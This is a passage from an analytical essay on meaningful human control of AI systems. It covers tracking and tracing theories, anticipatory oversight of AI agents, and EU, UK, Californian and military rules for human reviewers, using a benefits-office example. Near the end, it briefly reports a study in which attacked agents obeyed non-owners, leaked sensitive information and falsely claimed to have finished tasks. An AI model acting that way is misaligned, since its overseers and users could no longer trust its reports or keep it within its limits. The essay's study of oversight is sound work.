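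Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore disagree with Asaro, who wants a human decision close in time to each attack. The scholar Roorda argued that commanders keep sufficient control of an autonomous weapon if they follow targeting procedures such as NATO's before they deploy it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with him that control can work at a distance, but think he expects too much of existing procedures. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, listed what a general would have to judge before each deployment, including the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with it and whether staff could switch it off at once. Requiring generals to know all this doesn't ensure that they do. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that an unsupervised weapon that starts attacks in an unstructured environment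 would not be under meaningful human control.

Their account doesn't require a person to approve each decision, but it adds a lot of work elsewhere. When the caseworker clicks without judging, her approval doesn't help the office to track anything, because the result depends only on the system's output. If the office drops her approval and a manager tests the system on altered files, learns where it fails and accepts that he will have to answer for it, the office has more control than it had when she approved each decision. Removing a caseworker who reads the files and may refuse approval could reduce the office's control, since her judgement may be the only part of the process that responds to an insurer's letter.

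This kind of control doesn't protect people from those who have it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it. The manager who told the supplier to count every large deposit as monthly income seems to have meaningful control too, because the system does what he wants and he knows what it does. The family still loses its payments, but it can tell whom to blame.

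### Near and distant reasons

People usually have several reasons for an act, and a system can respond to some of them but not others. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, order reasons by how closely they bear on what a system does. A driver's intention to brake or steer right is a near, or "proximal", reason. Her plan to get home safely is more distant, or "distal", and the traffic laws and values of her society are more distant still.

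Near reasons are usually simpler and closer in time to the act than distant ones, but they count as near only because of their place in the order of reasons leading to the act. A vehicle on Mars may turn about 14 minutes after someone on Earth decides to steer it away from a crater, and that decision is still the nearest reason for the turn. People can also have a distant reason without any near ones. For example, a train passenger can plan to reach a town at a certain time without forming any intention about the train's speed at each bend.

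In 2016, a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a lorry crossing the road, and its driver died in the crash. The car responded well to his near reasons, because it would have slowed down if he had braked. But it failed to serve his intention to arrive alive, because it detected neither the lorry nor that he was no longer able to step in. If it had detected his inability to step in, it could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane when he ignored its warnings. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call this a control gap, since the driver had stopped carrying out his own plan and the car wasn't able to carry it out for him.

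An "approve" button has the same weakness. When the caseworker clicks "approve" in the kitchen fire case, the payment stops, as she intended. But she presumably also wants families to receive what they are entitled to, as does the legislature that wrote the rules. The office acts on the nearest reason but not on the more distant ones, so a working button is weak evidence that people control the outcome.

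Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that a system should follow a near reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distant one. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) retells their example of Lucy, who takes the wheel of her automated car on the way home. The car lets her drive until its sensors detect an obstruction and she fails to slow down. It then takes back control, because she also wants to arrive safely.

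The rule is appealing when the car is right to brake. But if the obstruction is a plastic bag, Lucy had good reason not to brake, and the car has overruled her to serve an aim she was already pursuing. A system that overrides people's instructions for the sake of their deeper plans needs to be better than they are at judging what those plans require.

### Four properties for designers

Tracking and tracing provide little guidance on how to build a system. In 2022, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed four properties a designer could look for. The examples here come from the benefits office.

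1. The system has an explicit moral operational design domain, and stays within it. Engineers already specify the conditions in which a self-driving car may operate, such as motorways in dry weather, and this adds moral limits. The office might rule that the system never stops a payment to a family that is about to lose its home.
2. People and the system have suitable and compatible representations of the task and of each other. If the caseworker takes "income" to mean wages and the system uses the word for any deposit, they don't.
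3. The people who are responsible have the ability and authority to control the system. The caseworker who may not refuse has the ability but lacks the authority.
4. There are explicit links between what the system does and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility. A log with the caseworker's name in it isn't enough if she believes that a second team checks every file.

The third property addresses the complaint that treating control as a single notion can hide whether a reviewer lacks knowledge or power. The first property is probably the most useful for a system that acts alone, because it lets people rule out certain acts without foreseeing every case. People still have to decide where the limits should be, which is the hardest question.

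### Whose reasons count?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open whose reasons a system should track, as long as the reasons are human. The system may ignore its operator if it tracks the relevant reasons of designers, legislators or others. For example, a self-driving car should follow traffic laws even if its passenger is in a hurry.

Veluwenkamp (2022) finds an ambiguity in what Mecacci and Santoni de Sio mean by a reason. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, and he treats it as a state of mind. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's lists of intentions and plans suggest that they want systems to track motivating reasons.

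Veluwenkamp argues that this can't be right, because the theory behind tracking is about normative reasons. A drug addict's behaviour follows her motives closely, but she lacks control because she doesn't respond to her good reasons to stop. By the same argument, a benefits system that carries out a manager's wish to save money, regardless of the rules, doesn't track normative reasons.

But normative reasons raise their own problem, because some moral theories hold that all such reasons are "agent-neutral", meaning that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. For a classical utilitarian, the suffering that a wrong stop causes is as much a reason for the programmer as for the manager or the caseworker. A system that tracks this reason tracks it for all of them, so we can't use tracking to tell which of them is responsible. Veluwenkamp says defenders of the account can reject those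 moral theories, go back to motives, or use tracing alone to determine who is responsible.

He prefers the last, which seems the best of the three. It also leads to a more natural conclusion about the commander with the indiscriminate weapon. The weapon isn't under meaningful control because it doesn't respond to the reasons against killing civilians, but the commander is responsible for the attack because he understands the weapon and chose to use it.

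### When the reasons don't settle the matter

Kozlovski raises a different problem. Even if everyone agrees whose reasons count, those reasons may not favour any single option. In an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither is better, but they aren't exactly equal either, because a slightly higher salary in law doesn't settle the choice, as it would if they were equal.

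When no common unit measures two values, a system that has to give an answer must still weigh them, using weights its designers supply. Kozlovski asks us to imagine software that calculates the best response to a mutiny by unpaid soldiers. An officer must weigh justice against expedience, and might reasonably negotiate or punish. The software could score each option, but the precision would be invented. The benefits office would face the same problem if it asked its system which of two equally desperate families should get the last emergency grant.

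The problem affects tracing too. Suppose a system recommends giving an organ to one patient rather than another, and cites the chosen patient's age. The doctor can repeat that reason, but she can't explain why it outweighed the good reasons to choose the other patient. To answer for the choice, she would need to know what trade-offs the designers built into the system.

Kozlovski thinks existing proposals don't solve this, because normative reasons are often the ones that fail to settle a choice, and limits on what a system may consider can leave several acceptable options. He also objects that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale seems to need a unit for measuring reasons. This objection is less convincing, because their rule only requires ordering reasons from near to distant. But the rule can't settle a choice when two equally distant reasons conflict, as saving public money and preventing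 hardship often do.

The system could make no recommendation in such cases, although this could make it much less useful if they are common. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that when the reasons don't settle a choice, people can create a new reason for one option by committing to it. If she is right, an automatic choice takes away a chance for people to decide what they stand for. For the emergency grant, the office could leave the choice to a person or openly adopt a lottery, either of which would be more honest than using a hidden weight.

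The philosopher Linda Eggert has criticised the popular notion of meaningful human control more broadly. According to *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), she raises problems of compliance, dignity and responsibility, all of which are recognisable in sectors such as healthcare and finance. The same worries apply to tracking and tracing. By Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own account, an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions, so control doesn't guarantee compliance with the law. A system that tracked every relevant reason could still kill someone no human had considered, which many people regard as an affront to dignity however accurate the system is. And a manager who can answer for the system may still be unable to answer for the stop in the kitchen fire case.

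### Agents that take many small actions

The benefits system makes one recommendation for each household, but an AI agent may take hundreds of small steps towards a goal. A designer who wants a person to stay in control can make the agent ask permission before each step. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains why this fails, using the example of an agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. The agent sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines unimportant requests, dealing with dozens of items an hour.

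If an AI agent handles 40 items an hour and asks the person overseeing it about each one, she gets 320 permission prompts in an eight-hour day. At 30 seconds each, they take two hours and 40 minutes, which is much of the time the agent was supposed to save. She will probably start to approve prompts without reading them, and if most of the agent's proposals are good, nobody will be able to tell from her approval rate.

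Even someone who paid perfect attention to each prompt could miss the worst problem, a pattern across many decisions. Over a week, the agent declines a series of meetings, each for a decent reason, such as a taken slot or a late request. Most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The head of the group cares deeply about mentoring and would object to the pattern, but she couldn't see it in any single refusal. The agent might also forward an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, with a good reason each time, and so circulate confidential work far more widely than she would have allowed.

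In Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's terms, the agent responds to near reasons but misses distant ones. But if people check only the overall pattern, they may not see it until the harm is done. Baum and colleagues therefore propose "anticipatory oversight", in which a person exercises much of their control before the agent acts.

She begins by writing what they call a normative agenda, which sets out the agent's purposes, the limits on what it may do, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand the matter back to her. For the correspondence agent, these might be to keep her calendar workable, never send unpublished work outside the group, put mentoring ahead of press interviews, and ask her before declining the same student twice.

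A good human secretary wouldn't need all of this in writing. Secretaries can learn what matters from colleagues, and their employers can ask whether they see why it matters. Baum and colleagues think that nobody can rely on an AI agent to learn in these ways, so its user has to make her distant reasons explicit. They accept that she can't foresee everything. After the agent has acted for a while, she inspects what it did across many cases, finds commitments she forgot to write down, and revises the agenda. The agent then follows the revised agenda until she reviews its actions again.

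Approval, understanding and responsibility all survive in this arrangement, but they move.

| Stage | Approval | Understanding | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the agenda | She approves rules and limits, not single acts | She must know her own commitments and where the agent is likely to fail | She has a duty to guard against the harms that her role makes her concern |
| Action | Nobody approves an act unless the agent hands it back to her | She needs to grasp the cases that come back, perhaps quickly | If her agenda was sound and the software didn't follow it, the provider has to answer |
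| Inspection | She can object to a pattern, but too late for acts that can't be undone | She learns what the agent did and what she left out | The students may ask her for an account, even if she wasn't at fault |
| Revision | She approves new rules | She must foresee how a change will work in other cases | She is at fault if she saw the problem and left the agenda as it was |

The arrangement is also a reply to Veluwenkamp's worry about reasons that belong to everybody. Baum and colleagues point out that the agenda contains reasons that apply to this person because of her roles. Anyone may have reason to want students to be well taught, but she supervises these students, so they can complain to her when the agent neglects them.

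Under anticipatory oversight, she still approves some acts one by one, and the conditions for handing a matter back determine which. If she chooses those conditions well, she might get five prompts a day instead of 320, and have time to think about each. The benefits office could do the same by letting the system continue payments to families with regular wages and sending a caseworker every proposal to stop payments.

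### Is this only an illusion of control?

An agenda, a schedule of inspections and a record of revisions can look impressive in an audit even if nobody uses them. Baum and colleagues accept this objection, and claim only that their proposal makes such "oversight theatre" easier to detect, not that it prevents it. A real agenda gives reasons as well as a checklist, and a real inspection involves comparing patterns of behaviour with those reasons. The user also has to answer for the results, whether or not she followed the procedure.

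Tracking provides a sharper test of control. If the head of the group adds a rule that the agent may not decline students without asking her, its behaviour should change. If it still declines as many students on its own as before, her rule has not given her control over that decision. She could run the same test before deployment by changing one rule at a time and comparing how the agent responds to the same set of old messages.

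She can pass the test without understanding her own rules. Suppose the supplier ships the agent with a 30-page standard agenda, and she accepts it with one click. She is then like the caseworker who clicks without judging, except that her single click covers thousands of acts. A bad rule that affects 2 per cent of 320 items a day will affect about 32 in a five-day week. Writing rules in advance gives people more control if they think about the rules, but otherwise it repeats their mistakes. Inspection limits the damage, but somebody has to set aside time for it, and Baum and colleagues warn that a user without support will fail at it even if the technology is sound.

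This arrangement also depends on the agent keeping to its limits. Baum and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues, who attacked working AI agents and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. Some agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, some disclosed sensitive information, and others reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. False reports are especially damaging here because a person inspecting an agent's work may have little else to go on. A user who writes an excellent agenda for such an agent, and fully understands it, may still not control what the agent does.

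Some limits don't rely on the agent's compliance. If the correspondence agent has no access to the folder of unpublished manuscripts, it can't forward them. Baum and colleagues call this containment and want it used alongside training that makes agents follow the agenda. But containment suits limits better than judgement, because restricting what an agent can access doesn't ensure that it gives mentoring its proper weight.

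Baum and colleagues conclude that today's agents don't seem to meet their conditions. Where the risks are high and effective oversight depends on those conditions, they say people should postpone deployment until agents meet them. The head of a research group might reasonably let an agent manage her calendar anyway, since she can apologise to a student and find another slot. A benefits office that can't show that its system keeps to its limits has a much weaker case for letting it stop payments alone. Until the office can show this, each decision to stop a payment still needs someone who reads the file and has the time and authority to refuse.

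## What does the law require of the person who reviews?

Laws on AI-assisted decisions give the reviewer one of two roles. Under data protection law, her involvement can exempt a decision from the rules on automated decisions, so an organisation has a reason to claim she was involved. Under the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must appoint someone to oversee it. In both cases, almost all the duties fall on the organisation rather than the reviewer.

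### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way, as stopping a family's benefits clearly does. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

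Read literally, the article requires only that a human take some part, so one click of approval would exempt the kitchen fire case from the rule. The EU's data protection authorities rejected that reading in 2018 guidance. They wrote that human involvement must be meaningful rather than "just a token gesture", and should come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. On their reading, the caseworker who clicks without judging fails the test because she doesn't consider the data, and the caseworker who may not refuse fails it because she lacks the authority to change the decision. The decisions they approve therefore still count as "solely" automated.

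In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. Without this ruling, applicants could have been left without an explanation of their score, because the lender couldn't give one and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to.

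So the person who signs at the end of a process may not be the one who made the decision. If the benefits office bought risk scores from a supplier and its caseworkers nearly always followed them, the supplier might legally be making the decisions. But it is hard to tell from how often people agree with a score how strongly they draw on it.

In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of how the assessor had actually used the personal data to reach its result. Providing a complex formula isn't enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may be. If the assessor claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to a court or regulator, which decides what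 the customer may see.

By that standard, the kitchen fire family might learn that the system would have continued their payments if it had left out the £2,400. That would help the family appeal, but it wouldn't improve the caseworker's understanding. This right to an explanation also covers only automated decisions, so it wouldn't apply to an office whose reviewers really judge the cases. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap by letting people affected by decisions based on many kinds of high-risk system ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, even if a person made the decision.

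### The British test and the red candidates

The UK has put the regulators' reading into legislation. Article 22A of the UK GDPR, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains this test in *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its 2026 findings on recruitment. A person is meaningfully involved if she can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Simply applying the system's result without considering whether it was appropriate doesn't count.

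The evidence the ICO saw indicated that most of the employers it looked at were making solely automated decisions, although they thought their tools only supported hiring managers. In one of its case studies, a tool rates candidates green, amber or red. The manager has been trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that she has rubber-stamped the red rejections. If 120 of 200 candidates were red, the employer would have made 120 solely automated decisions, however carefully the manager read the other files. The ICO also mentions a survey of 1,000 recruitment and human resources workers, in which 37 per cent said they automated rejections entirely.

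This manager has the candidates' answers on her screen and the power to overrule the tool, but uses neither for the red candidates. The ICO therefore assesses what she did in each case, and the same hiring round can contain both human and automated decisions.

The ICO also holds that people who design or configure a scoring model aren't involved in the decisions it later produces, because they can't alter a specific outcome. On that view, the experienced caseworker who approves 60 wage files under a policy of her own would be rubber-stamping all 60, even if the policy is sensible. British law allows this, because an organisation may fully automate most decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health data. The ICO lets employers choose between providing these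 safeguards and having a person meaningfully involved in every candidate's case.

### Knowledge, review and authority in California

California defines human involvement in more detail. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) regulates technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which it does if a business uses its output to make a decision "without human involvement". Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* (2025), a law firm's summary, quotes three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output and how to use it to make the decision, must review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The CPPA's official explanation, its *Final Statement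 of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025), confirms all three.

The knowledge condition is narrower than understanding. A reviewer could know exactly what a 72 per cent risk score means without knowing which kinds of cases the system tends to get wrong. The review condition partly makes up for this, since the insurer's letter would be relevant information in the kitchen fire case.

Businesses that use such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. They have to assess the risks, notify people beforehand, give them information about the logic and outcome on request, and usually let them opt out. The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, work and healthcare. The CPPA removed insurance, criminal justice and essential goods and services from the list to make the rules simpler to implement. The rules would not cover a public benefits office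 anyway, because California's privacy law applies to businesses.

An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions. The CPPA narrowed it after public comments, saying it wanted to focus for now on the riskier uses, those without any human involvement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), a US campaign group, objected that the narrower definition ignores evidence that people rely too much on automated systems. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Goes DOGE on Data Regulations for AI and Algorithms* warned that companies would claim a human was in control when someone was only "signing off on hundreds of automated decisions a day".

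The final definition excludes that person because she doesn't analyse anything, although outsiders may find that hard to prove. EPIC's objection is harder to answer. The participants in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment could read every résumé and reject any recommendation, yet they mostly followed the advice even when it was extremely biased. A business could plausibly argue that reviewers like them met all three conditions.

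### The AI Act, clause by clause

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. These include systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw benefits, which would include the caseworker's. Article 14 sets requirements for the company that develops the system (the provider), and Article 26 sets requirements for the organisation that uses it (the deployer).

| Clause | Requirement | What it gives the reviewer |
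|---|---|---|
| 14(1)–(2) | The provider designs the system so that people can oversee it effectively in use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Suitable tools |
| 14(3) | Oversight fits the risks, the system's autonomy and the context; the provider builds the measures in or specifies them for the deployer | Suitable tools |
| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it and notice malfunctions | Understanding of its limits |
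| 14(4)(b) | They can stay aware of automation bias | Understanding of her own weakness |
| 14(4)(c) | They can interpret the output correctly | Understanding of the recommendation |
| 14(4)(d) | They can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Power to refuse |
| 14(4)(e) | They can safely halt the system | Power to intervene |
| 14(5) | At least two competent people confirm a remote biometric identification before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and borders | A real approval |
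| 26(1), (4) | The deployer follows the provider's instructions and uses relevant, representative input data where it controls the data | Better recommendations |
| 26(2)–(3) | The deployer assigns oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but may organise its own resources | Understanding and power |
| 26(5)–(6) | The deployer monitors the system, reports serious incidents, suspends use if it finds certain risks, and keeps logs for at least six months | A record |
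| 26(7), (11) | The deployer tells its workers about systems used in the workplace, and tells people when a system helps to make decisions about them | Nothing directly |

The remaining paragraphs of Article 26 deal with registration, data protection assessments, police use of biometric identification and cooperation with authorities.

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand the system, but not that they understand a particular case. So the caseworker who clicks without judging could work with a compliant system. The office would breach Article 26 if it hadn't trained her, and arguably if it gave her too little time, since time seems a necessary form of support. But neither article requires her to open a file. The caseworker who may not refuse has a stronger position, because an office that forbids her to override the system withholds the authority that Article 26 requires.

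Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until December 2027, a European benefits office therefore has to rely mainly on the GDPR to determine what its reviewers must do.

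### Judgement over the use of force

The rules on weapons are vaguer. The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It calls for controls that trained operators can readily understand, and requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war. It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so a commander who limits a weapon's targets and area in advance may satisfy it.

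In the UN talks, the chair's 2025 draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The expert group's agreed 2023 report was more specific about some of the means: limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation, and training for operators. Neither the US nor the UN wording rules out defensive systems that people supervise without firing each shot themselves.

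The same flexibility makes these standards hard to apply to cases like the 20-second checks that Israeli officers described. Checking only a target's sex hardly seems an appropriate level of judgement, but neither standard defines how much a person must know before she authorises an attack.

### A gate or a switch

The laws also differ in where they place the reviewer in the process. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define a reviewer as in the loop if the process can't produce a decision without her, and on the loop if it can but she can prevent or change the result. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. A reviewer whose sign-off is compulsory is therefore in the loop, even if she gives it routinely.

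At level 5 of a well-known scale of automation, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves it, and at level 6 it does so unless she vetoes it within a limited time. Baum and Laux think this small step on the scale makes it easy to miss that her role changes in kind.

Under their definitions, the caseworker who may not refuse is a gate if payments continue until she clicks, even though the office can order her to click. If the system stops the payment at midnight whatever she does, she is neither a gate nor a switch, because the process doesn't need her and she can't change its result. Even then, the office could show an auditor her name and the time of her click.

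For Baum and Laux, human oversight is a demanding form of being on the loop. An overseer must be systematically prepared and in a position to monitor the system and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. They therefore think that the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether a human was present in the chain that led to the decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether a human was effective as an overseer. The caseworker who clicks 100 times was present but not effective. A family may be safer with an overseer who can intervene effectively than with a reviewer who has to approve every decision but does it poorly.

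They are right about the wording of Article 22, but the 2018 guidance already requires the reviewer to have authority and competence, and British law now requires meaningful involvement. The remaining difference is mainly that data protection law concerns single decisions, while the AI Act concerns the system as a whole. A supervisor who catches nine in ten of the system's mistakes might provide effective oversight under the AI Act. But if nobody looked at a particular family's file, the stop in that case could still be solely automated under data protection law.

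One person can have both roles. Article 14(4)(b) allows for this, since it mentions systems that give people recommendations for their decisions. Baum and Laux accept it but warn that keeping a critical distance may be harder for someone who oversees a process she helps to run.

### Can people do what these rules demand?

The American scholar Ben Green thinks most rules of this kind rest on a mistaken assumption about what people can do. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 require human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that the reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh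 all the relevant information instead of depending on its advice.

Green's first objection is that the evidence shows people can't do this reliably. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in the United States often overrule risk assessments, but frequently to detain people whom the tool recommended for release. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. The power to refuse can therefore add errors as well as remove them.

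Green's second objection is that a promise of human oversight makes flawed tools acceptable. In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a tool that may never change a sentence, and that a tool meant to improve sentences has to change some.

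Green adds that these policies shift blame from the people who choose a system to the people who operate it. In one case, Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have been more thorough, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they put such a system into use. He thinks this shift would be a problem even if oversight worked perfectly, because a careful reviewer can make it harder to argue that an agency shouldn't use a tool at all.

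Green therefore proposes institutional oversight in two stages. An agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions must first justify this in writing. Some uses would be off limits, such as facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
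|---|---|---|
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows it helps | Only people |
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows it helps |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency has to test whether they can do so, first with laypeople and then with its own staff. In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the justification and decides whether to approve it. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

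The benefits office would have to run its planted-error test before it bought the system. If its caseworkers missed most of the mistakes that depended on the rules, as Beck and colleagues' crowdworkers did, the office couldn't cite their review as a safeguard against such mistakes. Green thinks we should assume that oversight fails until someone shows that it works, and he would leave that to the office.

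### The case for oversight duties

Catching errors isn't the only reason to involve a person. In a 2023 article, the American law scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price listed nine roles a human in the loop can have, including justifying a decision, protecting the dignity of the people it affects and slowing a process down. They share Green's complaint that lawmakers often fail to say which of these they want. Evidence that reviewers miss errors doesn't show that they are bad at the other roles. For example, a caseworker who overlooks the insurer's letter may still correct the stop when the family rings her.

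Baum and Laux's reading of the AI Act suggests another reply. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so an office whose caseworkers demonstrably can't oversee the system isn't complying with it. Strict enforcement would keep some flawed tools out of use, much as Green wants. But this depends on somebody finding out whether the oversight works. When Green wrote, before the EU adopted the AI Act, he found no policy that required an agency to test in advance how people and the algorithm perform together.

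Green also argues that officials should improve or stop using an algorithm they trust only when people override it often. This is too strict for a system that is weak only in a known kind of case, such as files with a single large deposit. The evidence is also mixed. Green mentions an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that found staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

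These replies do not refute his strongest point. If a rule merely requires a reviewer, an office has no reason to find out whether she improves decisions, and it can blame her when she doesn't.

### Who is liable if the reviewer didn't understand?

If the caseworker approved the stop in the kitchen fire case without understanding it, the family's legal claim will usually be against the office. Under the GDPR, people claim compensation from the organisation that controls the processing of their data. The organisation can escape liability if it proves that it wasn't responsible for the damage in any way. But the Court of Justice held in a 2024 case about the German company juris that an organisation can't do this merely by pointing to a mistake by someone working under its authority, so the office can't escape liability just by saying that its caseworker should have read the file.

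The AI Act provides for fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover for breaches of the oversight duties, though each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined. The Act doesn't entitle the family to compensation, and in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI. The EU's new rules on defective products will apply to software sold after 9 December 2026, but they cover harm such as injury and damaged property, not lost benefits. The family would have to rely on an appeal, data protection law and the national law on wrongful acts by officials.

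National laws differ, but employers commonly have to pay for wrongs their staff commit at work. In Germany, the state pays in place of an official who breaches her duty, and can recover the money from her only if she acted intentionally or with gross negligence. A caseworker who had time to read her files and opened none might be grossly negligent. That would be much harder to say of a caseworker whose manager gave her 100 files a day and told her the system was nearly always right.

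Failing to understand a recommendation is rarely a defence in itself. In negligence cases, courts generally compare someone's conduct with what a reasonable person in the same position would have done, and a reasonable caseworker might have opened the file. A caseworker who had no authority to reject the recommendation has a better defence, because she couldn't lawfully have been expected to use a power she didn't have, however well she understood the recommendation.

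A reviewer can be personally prosecuted, as Uber's safety driver was. But most war crimes require intent or knowledge, so an officer who approves an unlawful attack without understanding it may not be guilty of one. The officer's commander may be guilty if the commander knew or should have known that his forces were committing crimes and failed to act. The state is responsible for its armed forces in any case.

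### The rules compared

None of the rules requires the reviewer herself to explain her decision to the person it affects. The table shows what each rule does require.

| Rule | Approval | Understanding | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidance | To fall outside the rule, a decision needs someone with authority to change it | She must be competent and consider all the relevant data | The organisation is liable for breaches and must explain automated decisions |
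| UK GDPR Article 22A, as the ICO applies it | The same, for each person affected | She must be competent and consider whether the result is appropriate | The organisation must offer safeguards if nobody was meaningfully involved |
| California's rules | To fall outside the rules, a decision needs someone with authority to make or change it | She must know how to use the output, and analyse it with other relevant information | The business must give notice and information, and usually an opt-out |
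| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Not needed for each decision, except in remote biometric identification, but overseers must be able to override the system | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and output, and be aware of automation bias | Provider and deployer have the duties and can face fines |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Not needed for each attack | Trained operators must be able to understand the controls | Commanders and operators must take appropriate care and follow the law of war |
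| UN expert group's report (2023) and draft (2025) | Not needed for each attack, but people must keep judgement and control suited to the context | Operators need training | Existing international law applies to states and individuals |

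## How should oversight be designed for each of the three?

An office can follow every rule on human oversight without having decided what its reviewers are meant to achieve. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, argues that this purpose should be decided first. She lists five common purposes of human control. They require people to be involved at different stages of a system's life, and they require different kinds of explanation. The last column of the table applies her list to the benefits office.

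| Purpose | What it calls for, according to Davidovic | What the benefits office would need |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and precision | A person wherever tests show that she reduces mistakes | Understanding and the power to act on it; approval of every case only if it helps |
| Responsibility and accountability | A clear assignment, to someone who knows enough to have a justified belief | Responsibility and understanding, but not necessarily approval of each case |
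| Morality and dignity | On most accounts, a person as the last link before the harm | Approval by someone who has understood the family's situation |
| Democratic engagement and consent | Affected people who understand the process well enough to agree, object or challenge it | Understanding on the family's side, and someone who has to answer it |
| Institutional stability | Sometimes only the appearance of control | Approval in form |

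These purposes can conflict. If tests showed that the caseworkers added more mistakes than they removed, an office that cared only about safety would take them off the task. One that cared about dignity would keep them and try to improve their work.

The last purpose, public trust, is the most doubtful. Davidovic mentions self-driving vehicles that keep a human backup because the backup makes the public trust them more, even if it makes them no safer. She leaves open whether this is a good reason. In a benefits office it would be a bad one, because a family that believes somebody has checked its case has less reason to appeal.

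### Approval: a refusal that takes effect

The caseworker's approval counts only if she has at least two options that lead to different results, the authority to choose any of them, and no reason to fear choosing one the system didn't recommend. If she refuses to stop the payments, they should continue until someone has settled the case. Refusing should take no more clicks or typing than approving.

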